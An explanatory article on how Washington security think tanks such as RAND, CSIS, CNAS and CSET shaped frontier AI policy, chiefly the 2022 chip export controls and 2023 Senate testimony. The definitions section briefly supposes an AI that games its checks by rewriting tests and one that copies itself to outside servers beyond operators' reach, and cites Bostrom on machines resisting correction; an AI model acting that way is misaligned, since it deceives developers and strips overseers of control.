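# How Washington's national security think tanks changed the debate on frontier AI risk, 2022 to 2025

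## What think tanks do in Washington, and how AI risk was discussed before 2022

A think tank is an organization outside government that produces policy research and advice, usually funded by grants, donations or contracts. Between 2022 and 2025, four that specialize in defense and foreign policy gave growing attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Over the same years, federal officials went from treating AI risk mainly as a technology ethics issue to treating it as an issue of national security and rivalry with China.

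The two developments happened over the same period, and in some cases there is evidence that one caused the other. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies had their own access to officials, and politicians of both parties had worried about China for years. Any of these could have led to similar policies without think tanks.

### How research reaches the people who decide

Written reports are the part of a think tank's work that outsiders see. In one of RAND's most famous, from 1954, a team under Albert Wohlstetter studied the overseas bases of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force. The team concluded that low-flying Soviet aircraft could destroy the bombers on the ground before anyone could retaliate, and recommended keeping them at scattered sites in the United States. *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, by Prasad and Schneider, recounts that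 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the force and had helped find RAND's first money, resisted the change because it would have reduced his authority. Wohlstetter went around him to the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations in full.

Think tanks influence policy through conversations with the right people as well as through published reports. Their staff often brief officials and congressional aides in private, and most of those meetings leave no public record, so any attempt to measure think tanks' influence has to rely on incomplete evidence.

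When a congressional committee invites an expert to testify, the expert's written statement and answers to questions go on the record. Official commissions also testify. In their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to two House subcommittees, eleven days after the commission delivered its final report. NSCAI was a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018, not a think tank. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

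Outsiders also help draft legislation. A busy congressional office is more likely to act on a proposal that already reads like a bill, and NSCAI published draft legislative language in an appendix to *The Final Report*. When a think tank drafts text for a senator's staff, it usually sends it by email, and the public sees only the bill.

Finally, think tanks influence policy when their staff move into government. When Robert McNamara took over the Defense Department in 1961, he brought in a group of RAND scholars, the "Whiz Kids", who ran its budget and could apply RAND's ideas without having to persuade the department first. Their lasting contribution was a budgeting system that used models to find the most cost-effective route to a stated goal. In 1965 President Johnson required nearly every executive agency to adopt it.

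### The four organizations

RAND, the oldest, began in 1945 as a research project for the Army Air Forces. It started with $10 million in unspent war funds, soon received a grant from the Ford Foundation, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It first studied nuclear strategy, satellites and game theory, and later added health, education and policing. RAND took in over $350 million in 2022, much of it from military contracts. It does a good part of its defense work through federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations operate for government sponsors under long-term agreements. RAND runs such centers for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, which gives its analysts unusual access to the sponsors' plans and data.

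Funding a think tank also gives the sponsor leverage over it. The Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959, after RAND analysts judged the Navy's Polaris missile superior to the Air Force's own bombers. Prasad and Schneider attribute the freeze partly to these disputes and partly to general budget cuts, so it is only partial evidence of sponsor pressure. In 1958 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to bar federal money for studies of American surrender, in response to a RAND paper on the history of surrender.

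Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it has been independent since 1987. Companies, foundations and governments, including foreign ones, fund its work, which covers nearly all of foreign and defense policy. CNAS is smaller. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Pentagon officials, founded it in 2007, and both held senior posts in the Obama administration two years later. It focuses mainly on defense strategy, and its donors include foundations, defense contractors and technology companies.

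CSET opened in January 2019 with AI as its first subject. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation that made grants out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI, gave it $55 million over five years. In explaining the grant on its public page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation's staff agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security policymakers were "often overly focused on technological superiority". Danzig had argued that superiority does nothing to prevent accidents or effects that emerge only when many systems interact. Open Philanthropy's staff thought some of the worst dangers of advanced AI, including arms races, belonged to those categories, and that a single-minded pursuit of the lead could make them worse.

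The funder paid for a security think tank partly to change how the security community thought. The plan was for CSET to write for and brief policy audiences, and to train staff and students "for key roles within the policy community".

On the same page, Open Philanthropy listed its doubts about the grant. CSET's advice might be premature, since nobody understood the risks well, and drawing attention to AI as a security matter might bring on regulation too early. The case for the grant also depended heavily on the center's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence community's research agency and would later become president of RAND. If he left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support. Matheny's founding team included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and William Hannas, previously a leading analyst of Chinese science at the CIA. Two more grants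 in 2021 brought Open Philanthropy's total to almost $102 million. Other grants were much smaller, such as $3 million from the Hewlett Foundation in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, recorded under *Georgetown University*.

### Ethics, competition and misaligned machines

The documents of this period are hard to follow without distinguishing alignment, loss of control and misuse. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One example of an alignment failure is a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and learns to rewrite the tests. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, for example because an agent has copied itself to outside servers and its operators cannot find all the copies. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system's help, as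 when a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware. Security agencies were built to deal with adversaries and have long experience with human culprits, so misuse fits their work more easily than alignment failures, which have no culprit.

The White House's main public statement on AI risk in 2022 was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It is the clearest official example of the ethics framing, which treats AI risk as a matter of bias, privacy, fairness and accountability to the people affected. The *Blueprint* focused on harms that had already happened, such as hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities, patient-care systems that proved unsafe, and data collection without consent. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access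 to a human alternative.

The principles applied to any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. They therefore covered even a crude scoring formula that decides who gets an apartment. People concerned with frontier AI instead classify systems by how capable they are.

The Blueprint was not binding. It also stated that its principles did not limit lawful law enforcement, national security or intelligence work, and pointed to separate ethics policies at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* includes the objection that leaving out law enforcement could prolong the excessive surveillance of some communities. The omission of national security drew less complaint in that passage, but it probably mattered more for what came later. It meant that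 the government's leading statement on AI ethics left the defense think tanks' main subject for others to address.

The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), delivered in March 2021, is the standard text of the competition framing, which treats AI mainly as a race for power with a rival state. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that America was unprepared "to defend or compete in the AI era" and that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted a new White House council on technology competitiveness, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip manufacturing, and $40 billion for federal AI research as a "modest down payment".

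The commissioners did discuss safety, in a chapter summarized in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. They worried that AI systems were brittle outside familiar conditions, open to attack and prone to bias, and that operators trusted them too much or too little. They asked for better testing and for a full-time official responsible for the subject in each relevant department. They treated safety as a condition of fielding AI quickly, reasoning that leaders would not adopt systems that failed unpredictably and Congress would not fund them. Loss of control is not among the five challenges they listed, perhaps because NSCAI judged breakthroughs toward more general AI to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", as it wrote in a January 2021 draft.

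Others thought the question needed immediate attention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people, with goals that differed from theirs, would have reason to gather resources and resist correction whatever those goals were. In September 2020, three organizations that shared this concern, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), sent the commission their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*.

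They wrote almost entirely in the commission's language. They argued that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of security thinking about AI, and that the government needed an "expansive view of national security" that included accidents, pandemics and unintended escalation. They also asked for new posts on the National Security Council, the president's security staff, to coordinate AI policy. Half a sentence covered misalignment "between AI objective functions and human goals", which they listed with malfunctions and unexpected interactions as one of several ways that AI could fail inside nuclear command systems or power grids.

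This is an early case of the security framing, which treats AI risk as a threat to the nation, whether from weapons, cyberattack, the theft of models or loss of control. Groups worried about catastrophe were already describing their concern in security terms two years before ChatGPT, so the practice predates the four think tanks' work after 2022.

### Securitization

Starting in the late 1980s, the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed a theory of how such translations succeed. They called the process securitization. In their view, a danger becomes a security issue only when a speaker claims that it threatens the survival of an object people value, usually the state, and an audience accepts the claim. That acceptance then justifies an exceptional measure that ordinary politics would not have allowed. For example, a researcher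 might tell senators that a rival could use AI to black out American cities. If the senators agree and Congress lets an agency block AI products in secret, the issue has been securitized. If the senators are not persuaded, the researcher has made only what the theorists call a securitizing move.

Securitization theory does not address whether the threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) write in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful case shows only that the portrayal of the threat was persuasive.

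Securitization theory is weakest on the question of which audience a claim must persuade, and how far. Buzan and his colleagues asked only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, quotes critics who complain that nobody can say when that has happened. Some scholars look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. Others ask which audience counts. In 2003 Tony Blair never persuaded the British public to support invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, the audience with the power to authorize the war. In Washington, the audience that matters for a technical subject may be a few dozen committee members, agency heads and White House staff, few enough for a think tank to brief in person.

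Many government responses to AI are also not exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who apply the theory to AI, therefore borrow a distinction between describing a security problem as a threat and describing it as a risk. People who describe a threat name an enemy to justify secrecy or emergency powers, while people who describe a risk point to conditions that could lead to harm to justify precautions, such as safety margins, within normal regulation.

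### Four tests for influence

Securitization theory explains how a claim wins acceptance, but gives no credit to one speaker over another when several make the same claim. For that, four tests are useful:

1. The think tank spoke first. Its proposal was public, or provably in officials' hands, before the government adopted the idea.
2. The wording matches. An unusual phrase, threshold or dollar figure counts for a good deal, a common one for very little.
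3. Its people were in the room. Current or former staff worked in the office that made the decision, or advised it.
4. Rival explanations are weaker. Corporate lobbying, a startling new product or officials' prior convictions would not have produced the same result on their own.

The wording test can be decisive. The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged Congress to reach $32 billion a year in non-defense AI spending and named NSCAI's final report as the source of the figure. Most cases are harder to settle. Calls for testing AI systems before release, for example, are almost no evidence of who influenced whom, because the Blueprint called for "pre-deployment testing" to protect civil rights, while NSCAI wanted new test methods for the military.

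NSCAI's report shows that the tests can give different results. CNAS and CSET had both published on Chinese AI or the competition for talent by the end of 2019, and the commission's draft cites both, including CSET's figures on foreign students who turned down American universities. NSCAI lists Matheny as a commissioner from Georgetown, and Work had once been chief executive of CNAS. The two think tanks therefore score well on the tests of timing and people.

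CNAS and CSET supplied the commissioners with evidence, but the commissioners had plenty of other reasons to reach their conclusion. The same draft cites *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a paper Schmidt co-wrote in August 2020, so the chairman hardly needed convincing. Congress had told the commission to address national security and defense needs, and federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff, as NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges. The technology industry also had seats on the commission. Commissioners from Microsoft and Google abstained on two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the race with China as largely the industry's story. Two CNAS staff members praised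 the report on the day it came out, as quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, but they were agreeing with a position the government's own commission had just taken.

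## Chip export controls from October 2022

Export controls are rules that require a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department used them to cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Restricting access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, became the US government's first security tool for influencing frontier AI.

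The rules came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain them. CSET researchers had been writing about chips as a point of control since 2019, and several had gone on to work in the White House.

### Why CSET picked hardware

In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and the department asked for public comments. CSET, which opened in January 2019, wrote on January 10 to Matthew Borman, the Commerce official responsible for export controls (CSET 2019). CSET told him it was already studying AI exports and that the risks would be substantial if democracies lost their lead.

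Commerce first had to know which part of AI a government could withhold. In CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, Carrick Flynn argued that controls on general-purpose software, untrained algorithms and ordinary datasets would fail and sour the government's relations with AI companies. Existing rules covered software and data with a specific military use. He considered hardware more promising because a few firms in allied countries made equipment that nobody else could supply.

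Saif Khan and Alexander Mann gave the technical reason for restricting chip exports in CSET's *AI Chips*. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of simple, predictable calculations that do not depend on one another. A chip that does many of them at once can be tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than a general-purpose processor. Older AI chips can do this work, but they use so much electricity that the total cost rises at least tenfold. Training a leading model could already take a month and cost $100 million, so a developer without modern AI chips would soon fall behind.

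Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography, which uses light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon, as the narrowest point in the supply chain. The extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features cost more than $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next best kind. Khan expected that without these machines, and other tools from the United States and Japan, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90-nanometer chips at best. Leading AI chips were at 16 nanometers or below (the smaller the number, the more advanced the chip).

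In an endnote, Khan suggested "presumptive denial", meaning that officials would refuse most or all license applications for such machines. He also warned that equipment makers would lose revenue, that some might move to countries without controls, as satellite makers had done, and that China could retaliate.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, recommended that democracies withhold chipmaking equipment from China but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. China would then stay dependent on imports, and governments could still refuse chips to its military and surveillance agencies. CSET did not recommend a general ban on selling AI chips to China. Flynn thought that restricting chips before equipment would push China to build its own factories. Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would cut China's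 share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, kept to this position and warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies were about $15 billion a year.

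One proposal in the same brief came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Khan suggested tracking who bought AI chips in countries of concern, and withholding them from anyone whose unsafe or unethical AI development could start a race to the bottom on safety. Two months later, he and researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI. They thanked Matheny and Toner for comments. The people who worked out the chip strategy therefore knew the people who worried about catastrophic AI risk, and shared some of their ideas.

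### Four people who moved from CSET to the White House

Before the inauguration, the Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021) named Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, as senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He had also worked there under President Obama, so he had ties to the council that did not come from CSET. The same release named Peter Harrell, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, to the post for international economics.

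Jason Matheny followed in March 2021. According to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021), he became both deputy director for national security at the White House science office and coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council. His biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, also lists him as deputy assistant to the president. He left for RAND in June 2022, four months before the chip rules.

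Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructed this arrangement from government records. Buchanan told the newspaper that he was on leave from his professorship and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and later the White House's special adviser on AI, as Gregory Allen said when introducing him in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

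Saif Khan held the same title of director for technology and national security while also serving as a visiting professor at ARLIS. He later became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI, according to *Saif Khan*, a biography published by IFP, the think tank he joined afterwards. Khan, who had written CSET's chip papers, thus helped make chip policy first in the White House and then at the Commerce Department, which issues the export licenses.

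Buchanan described their work in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider. Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and Buchanan were among a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that compute mattered. Buchanan's conviction came largely from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them, and from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. He had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Washington should pay less attention to data and more to computing power.

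By his account, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while most of the White House dealt with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Persuading the rest of the government still took until 2022. In one meeting, an official told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but the government dealt in practice. Buchanan agreed that the theory had been the easy part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020.

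Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which supports the controls, and Buchanan does some advising for it.

### What the October 7 rules did

Sullivan announced the principle behind the rules in a September 2022 speech. The United States had traditionally tried to stay about two generations of chip technology ahead of China, but he said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Schneider quotes the line in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, where Chhabra explains that the two-generation target dated from after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival planning to fight it.

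Three weeks after the speech, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the rules. The most widely read explanation came from Gregory Allen, who directed AI governance work at CSIS, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A chip fell under the new restriction if it met two conditions at once:

1. It could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second.
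2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a speed known as its interconnect.

Interconnect matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A video game console chip can be very powerful, but it works alone and does not need a fast interconnect, so China could still buy it.

Anyone who wanted to sell a restricted chip to China had to apply for a license and faced a "presumption of denial". Allen described this as a legal license requirement that amounted to a ban in practice. The rule covered every buyer in China, including American companies with data centers there. BIS was more lenient with foreign chipmakers' factories. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rules, notes an exception for chipmaking items going to American-owned plants in China, and Allen writes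 that South Korean plants could also get licenses without facing the presumption.

A restriction on American exports alone would have left China free to order chips from Taiwan. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. For example, a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to produce an AI chip for a Chinese designer needs a US license to ship it, and may lose access to those machines if it ships without one. The Trump administration had used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Khan had cited that case in his 2021 brief as proof that the tool worked, because Taiwan's largest chipmaker complied.

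Allen saw the rules as an attack on four "chokepoints", each blocking a way around the one before. China could not buy the best AI chips. To design its own, it would need design software, and three companies based in the United States dominated that market. To make chips at home, it would need American equipment, and BIS now restricted equipment for logic chips at about 16 nanometers or below and for advanced memory chips. To build the equipment itself, it would need American components, which BIS also restricted.

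The equipment rules went beyond slowing China down. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had only that year begun mass production at 14 nanometers, eight years after Intel. BIS blocked shipments of machines to that production line, including older models. Allen concluded that the administration was "strangling with an intent to kill". Another CSIS paper, *A Seismic Shift*, points out that BIS mostly used legal tools it already had, but combined them in a new way. Companies struggled to understand the rules, and had already sent Assistant Secretary Kendler more than 100 questions when she briefed them six days after the release (Kendler 2022).

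### Military reasons and worries about AI itself

Officials publicly justified the rules on military and human rights grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the targets as high-end chips "used in military applications". Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses in the text of the rule.

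In Allen's reading, the Biden administration's concern was military, but it banned sales to civilian buyers as well because it had given up on separating the two. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but the centers bought them through shell companies and went on building world-class supercomputers. China also has a policy, "military-civil fusion", of making commercial technology available to its armed forces.

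Chhabra and Buchanan differ somewhat on how much expectations about AI drove the decision. Buchanan says that officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, that these reasons were true, and that the policy made sense "independent of AGI considerations". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Chhabra says that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, and that weapons design was the easiest reason to explain. He adds that weapons designers use too few chips for export controls to really affect them. Schneider put their share of the chips at 0.5 to 2 percent.

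Chhabra's account fits the design of the rules better. Limiting interconnect speed is a sensible way to keep tens of thousands of chips out of the data centers where companies train large models. It would be an odd way to keep a few chips from a weapons laboratory, which could smuggle them in. Allen also noted that BIS planned to keep the performance limits fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China's disadvantage would grow every year. He took this as a sign that the administration believed "the hype" about AI.

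None of this shows that officials feared losing control of AI. Chhabra was concerned that China's military and intelligence services would use powerful models. BIS did not cite Khan's earlier idea of withholding chips from developers who neglected safety. Researchers who cared about both AI safety and competition with China had helped bring compute under government control, but the government acted on the argument about competition.

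### How much CSET influenced the rules

CSET's proposals came before the October 2022 controls. Its letter reached Commerce in January 2019, and by January 2021 Khan had published the case for equipment controls, presumptive denial and the foreign direct product rule. However, the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady notes that NSCAI also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, though Matheny sat on that commission. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machine to China when Khan and Flynn wrote about it in 2020.

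The wording test gives much weaker support. "Presumption of denial" was a standard licensing term, and Khan noted that the government already applied it to Huawei. He had identified the chips to watch by type, as leading-edge server processors, while BIS set limits on speed. On the central question of whether to sell AI chips to Chinese companies, BIS did the opposite of what CSET had advised. Khan may have changed his mind once he was in government, or colleagues may have overruled him, but the public record does not settle the question.

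The strongest evidence is about personnel. Three of the five people on Buchanan's list came from CSET, and all three worked on the National Security Council staff that pushed the policy through. Matheny, who had led CSET, recruited one of them.

Corporate lobbying does not explain the controls, because Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, opposed them. A stronger alternative explanation is that Washington was already moving in this direction. Congress had asked for new controls in 2018, and the Trump administration had acted against Huawei. Tougher rules on chipmaking equipment would probably have come anyway. But a limit based on the training of large AI models, written before ChatGPT made such models famous, seems much less likely without this group. Its members gained their influence by holding office, while CSET brought several of them together, funded the research and gave them standing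 as experts.

### Did the controls help China's chip industry?

Nvidia disclosed in early September 2022 that the Commerce Department had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, a month before the full rules came out. Critics immediately objected that the policy would help Chinese chip designers by sending them Nvidia's customers in China. Until then, those designers had too few customers to fund products that could compete with Nvidia's.

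Allen accepted the reasoning but thought it applied only to a policy that stopped at chips. With all four chokepoints closed, Chinese designers would have the customers but no advanced factory to make their products. Flynn had made nearly the same argument in 2020 when he urged Washington to control equipment first. A 2020 report summarized in CSIS's *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, however, concluded that China would build its own industry whether or not the United States kept selling. Chhabra agrees, and describes China's practice in one sector after another as "buy it until you can make it".

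Allen's reply depended on the equipment controls working, but for several years they had gaps. The United States had acted alone. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, a 2023 War on the Rocks article by CNAS analysts, called this a "risky gamble." Japan and the Netherlands, which make the lithography machines at the center of Khan's strategy, announced their own controls only in May and June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China*. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC, whose 14-nanometer line the rules were meant to shut down. Khan had written in 2019 that ASML's second-best machines could make 7-nanometer chips.

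Schneider told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, partly because BIS might list one factory and leave out another across the street. Buchanan said with hindsight he would have moved earlier and more aggressively. One option was to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment too, banning it outright instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese.

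It is difficult to say what China would have built without the controls. Its government had planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, well before October 2022. Chhabra argues that Chinese AI companies already have the engineers, electricity and money, so they would be much closer to American companies if they had unlimited chips. But a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that China's AI industry remained competitive despite successive administrations' efforts to restrict it.

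### From tightening to selling again

Within weeks, Nvidia got around the two conditions by slowing the interconnect of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the result to China as the A800. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it rewrote the limits around total processing power and performance density, which is processing power relative to a chip's size, and extended the controls to more equipment. Buchanan says the government should have used performance density from the start. Further updates followed in December 2024 and January 2025, including controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip.

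Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the 2023 limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 by requiring a license, then reversed itself in July and allowed sales. In August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review. The administration also withdrew a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the controls on China's access to Nvidia's best chips stayed in place. The Washington Examiner therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports."

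Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision by saying that Chinese developers should become dependent on American technology. Khan and Flynn recommended a similar approach in 2020, but paired with a near-total ban on equipment sales. Chhabra, once their colleague at CSET, now rejects the idea and asks for an example of any industry in which it has worked against China.

CNAS moved in the opposite direction from the administration. CNAS's *Rewire* had recommended deeper controls on equipment and components, in cooperation with allies. By May 2026, CNAS (2026) was also arguing against selling AI chips to China, because every sale adds to the compute that the Chinese Communist Party can use. A newer, commercial reason was that American AI companies could not get enough chips, so CNAS wanted the scarce supply to go to the United States and its allies, with technology to verify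 the chips' location so that smugglers could not divert them.

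## Think tank witnesses in Congress, 2023

Nine months after leaving the White House, Matheny was back before Congress as president of RAND. He testified on AI three times between March and June 2023, while committees in both chambers were trying to understand ChatGPT. On September 19, all the witnesses on a Senate panel came from RAND, CSIS and CSET. The transcripts are among the few places where outsiders can compare what think tank staff asked for with how lawmakers responded.

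### How a witness gets a seat

Committees choose their witnesses, so testimony is limited evidence of influence. Members rarely argue about the choice in public, but two senators did on March 8, 2023, at a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI. Their argument is in the first pages of the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

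Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, said that planning had started a month ahead. The Republicans had received the names of three witnesses, and staff from both parties had interviewed each of them. The Republicans could add their own witness but named nobody until 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin then proposed the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson, by video. Peters insisted that Peterson appear in person, like everyone else. Johnson called this a pretext, read out parts of Peterson's written statement, and announced that no Republicans would attend.

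Peterson's statement described the danger that governments would combine AI with cameras and financial records to control their own citizens, which none of the three invited witnesses put first. The statement went into the printed record, but nobody could question him about it. Only Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, questioned the three witnesses.

Staff interview witnesses in advance, so senators know roughly what they will hear. An invitation is therefore better evidence that a committee already cared about a subject than that the witness persuaded it to care. A transcript shows when particular lawmakers heard a proposal and in what words, so it helps with the tests of timing and wording. It helps much less with rival explanations, since a senator who repeats a witness's point may have believed it for years. It is more telling when a lawmaker's remarks change during a hearing,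 or when a lawmaker asks a witness to put a proposal in writing.

### Bias and bioweapons at the same table

All three witnesses on March 8 wanted the government to do more about AI, but they were worried about different things.

| Witness | Main risk | Who suffers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Reeve Givens, Center for Democracy and Technology (a civil liberties group) | Unreliable, biased and unexplained systems in hiring, housing, lending and public benefits | Applicants, and the businesses and agencies that rely on the tools | Federal guidance, documentation of high-risk tools, stricter rules for government purchases |
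| Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Brown University | Opaque algorithms that fail without anyone noticing | Patients, defendants, job seekers, borrowers | Laws on testing, discrimination, privacy and human supervision, for companies as well as government |
| Jason Matheny, RAND | New cyberweapons, mass disinformation, engineered pathogens | The country as a whole | Tracking of AI hardware, possible regulation, more intelligence on foreign AI, biodefense |

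Givens and Venkatasubramanian described harm that automated systems had already done. Givens described a Michigan computer system that wrongly labeled up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraud. The state garnished wages and seized money from bank accounts, some people went bankrupt, and Michigan later paid victims millions of dollars. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* at the White House, explained that such errors are hard to catch because machine learning systems derive their rules from data. Even the developers may not know how a system reaches an answer or when it will fail. One hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions began rejecting women, whom it identified by details such as a degree from Smith College.

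Most of the dangers Matheny described had not yet arisen. In his written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) gave four reasons why security agencies would struggle with them. Private companies developed the technology, largely outside the agencies' reach. It was changing faster than the government could. Most of the people able to assess it worked in industry. And AI left none of the usual signs that help intelligence analysts distinguish harmful use from harmless use, or deliberate acts from accidents.

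Matheny's proposal to track where AI hardware goes and what people use it for extended Khan's 2021 idea of tracking chip buyers. He came closest to addressing alignment when he asked that federal buyers demand safeguards against AI systems misbehaving "due to accidents or adversaries".

Senators mostly asked each witness about his specialty, so neither set of concerns displaced the other. Peters spent his first round on opaque algorithms and bias. Alex Padilla of California asked Venkatasubramanian about the lack of diversity in computer science and Matheny about election disinformation. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire put three of her four questions to Matheny, who told her that models able to write software could give many more people the hacking abilities that only governments had. When Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked Venkatasubramanian about cyber defense, he passed the question to Matheny.

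Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Matheny raised different issues about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. Matheny warned that people could misuse them. Blumenthal, who was promoting a bill to protect children online, replied that publishing models was one way to get the transparency he wanted.

Near the end of the hearing, Peters asked all three how likely AGI was and what risks it posed. None of them described a system that people could no longer control. Givens and Venkatasubramanian answered that AGI would magnify problems people already had, and that the government should fix those first. "AGI does not keep me up at night," said Venkatasubramanian, who worried about people going to jail because of a software error. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was. He listed steps that made sense either way, including outside audits of AI systems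 and control over where large amounts of compute went.

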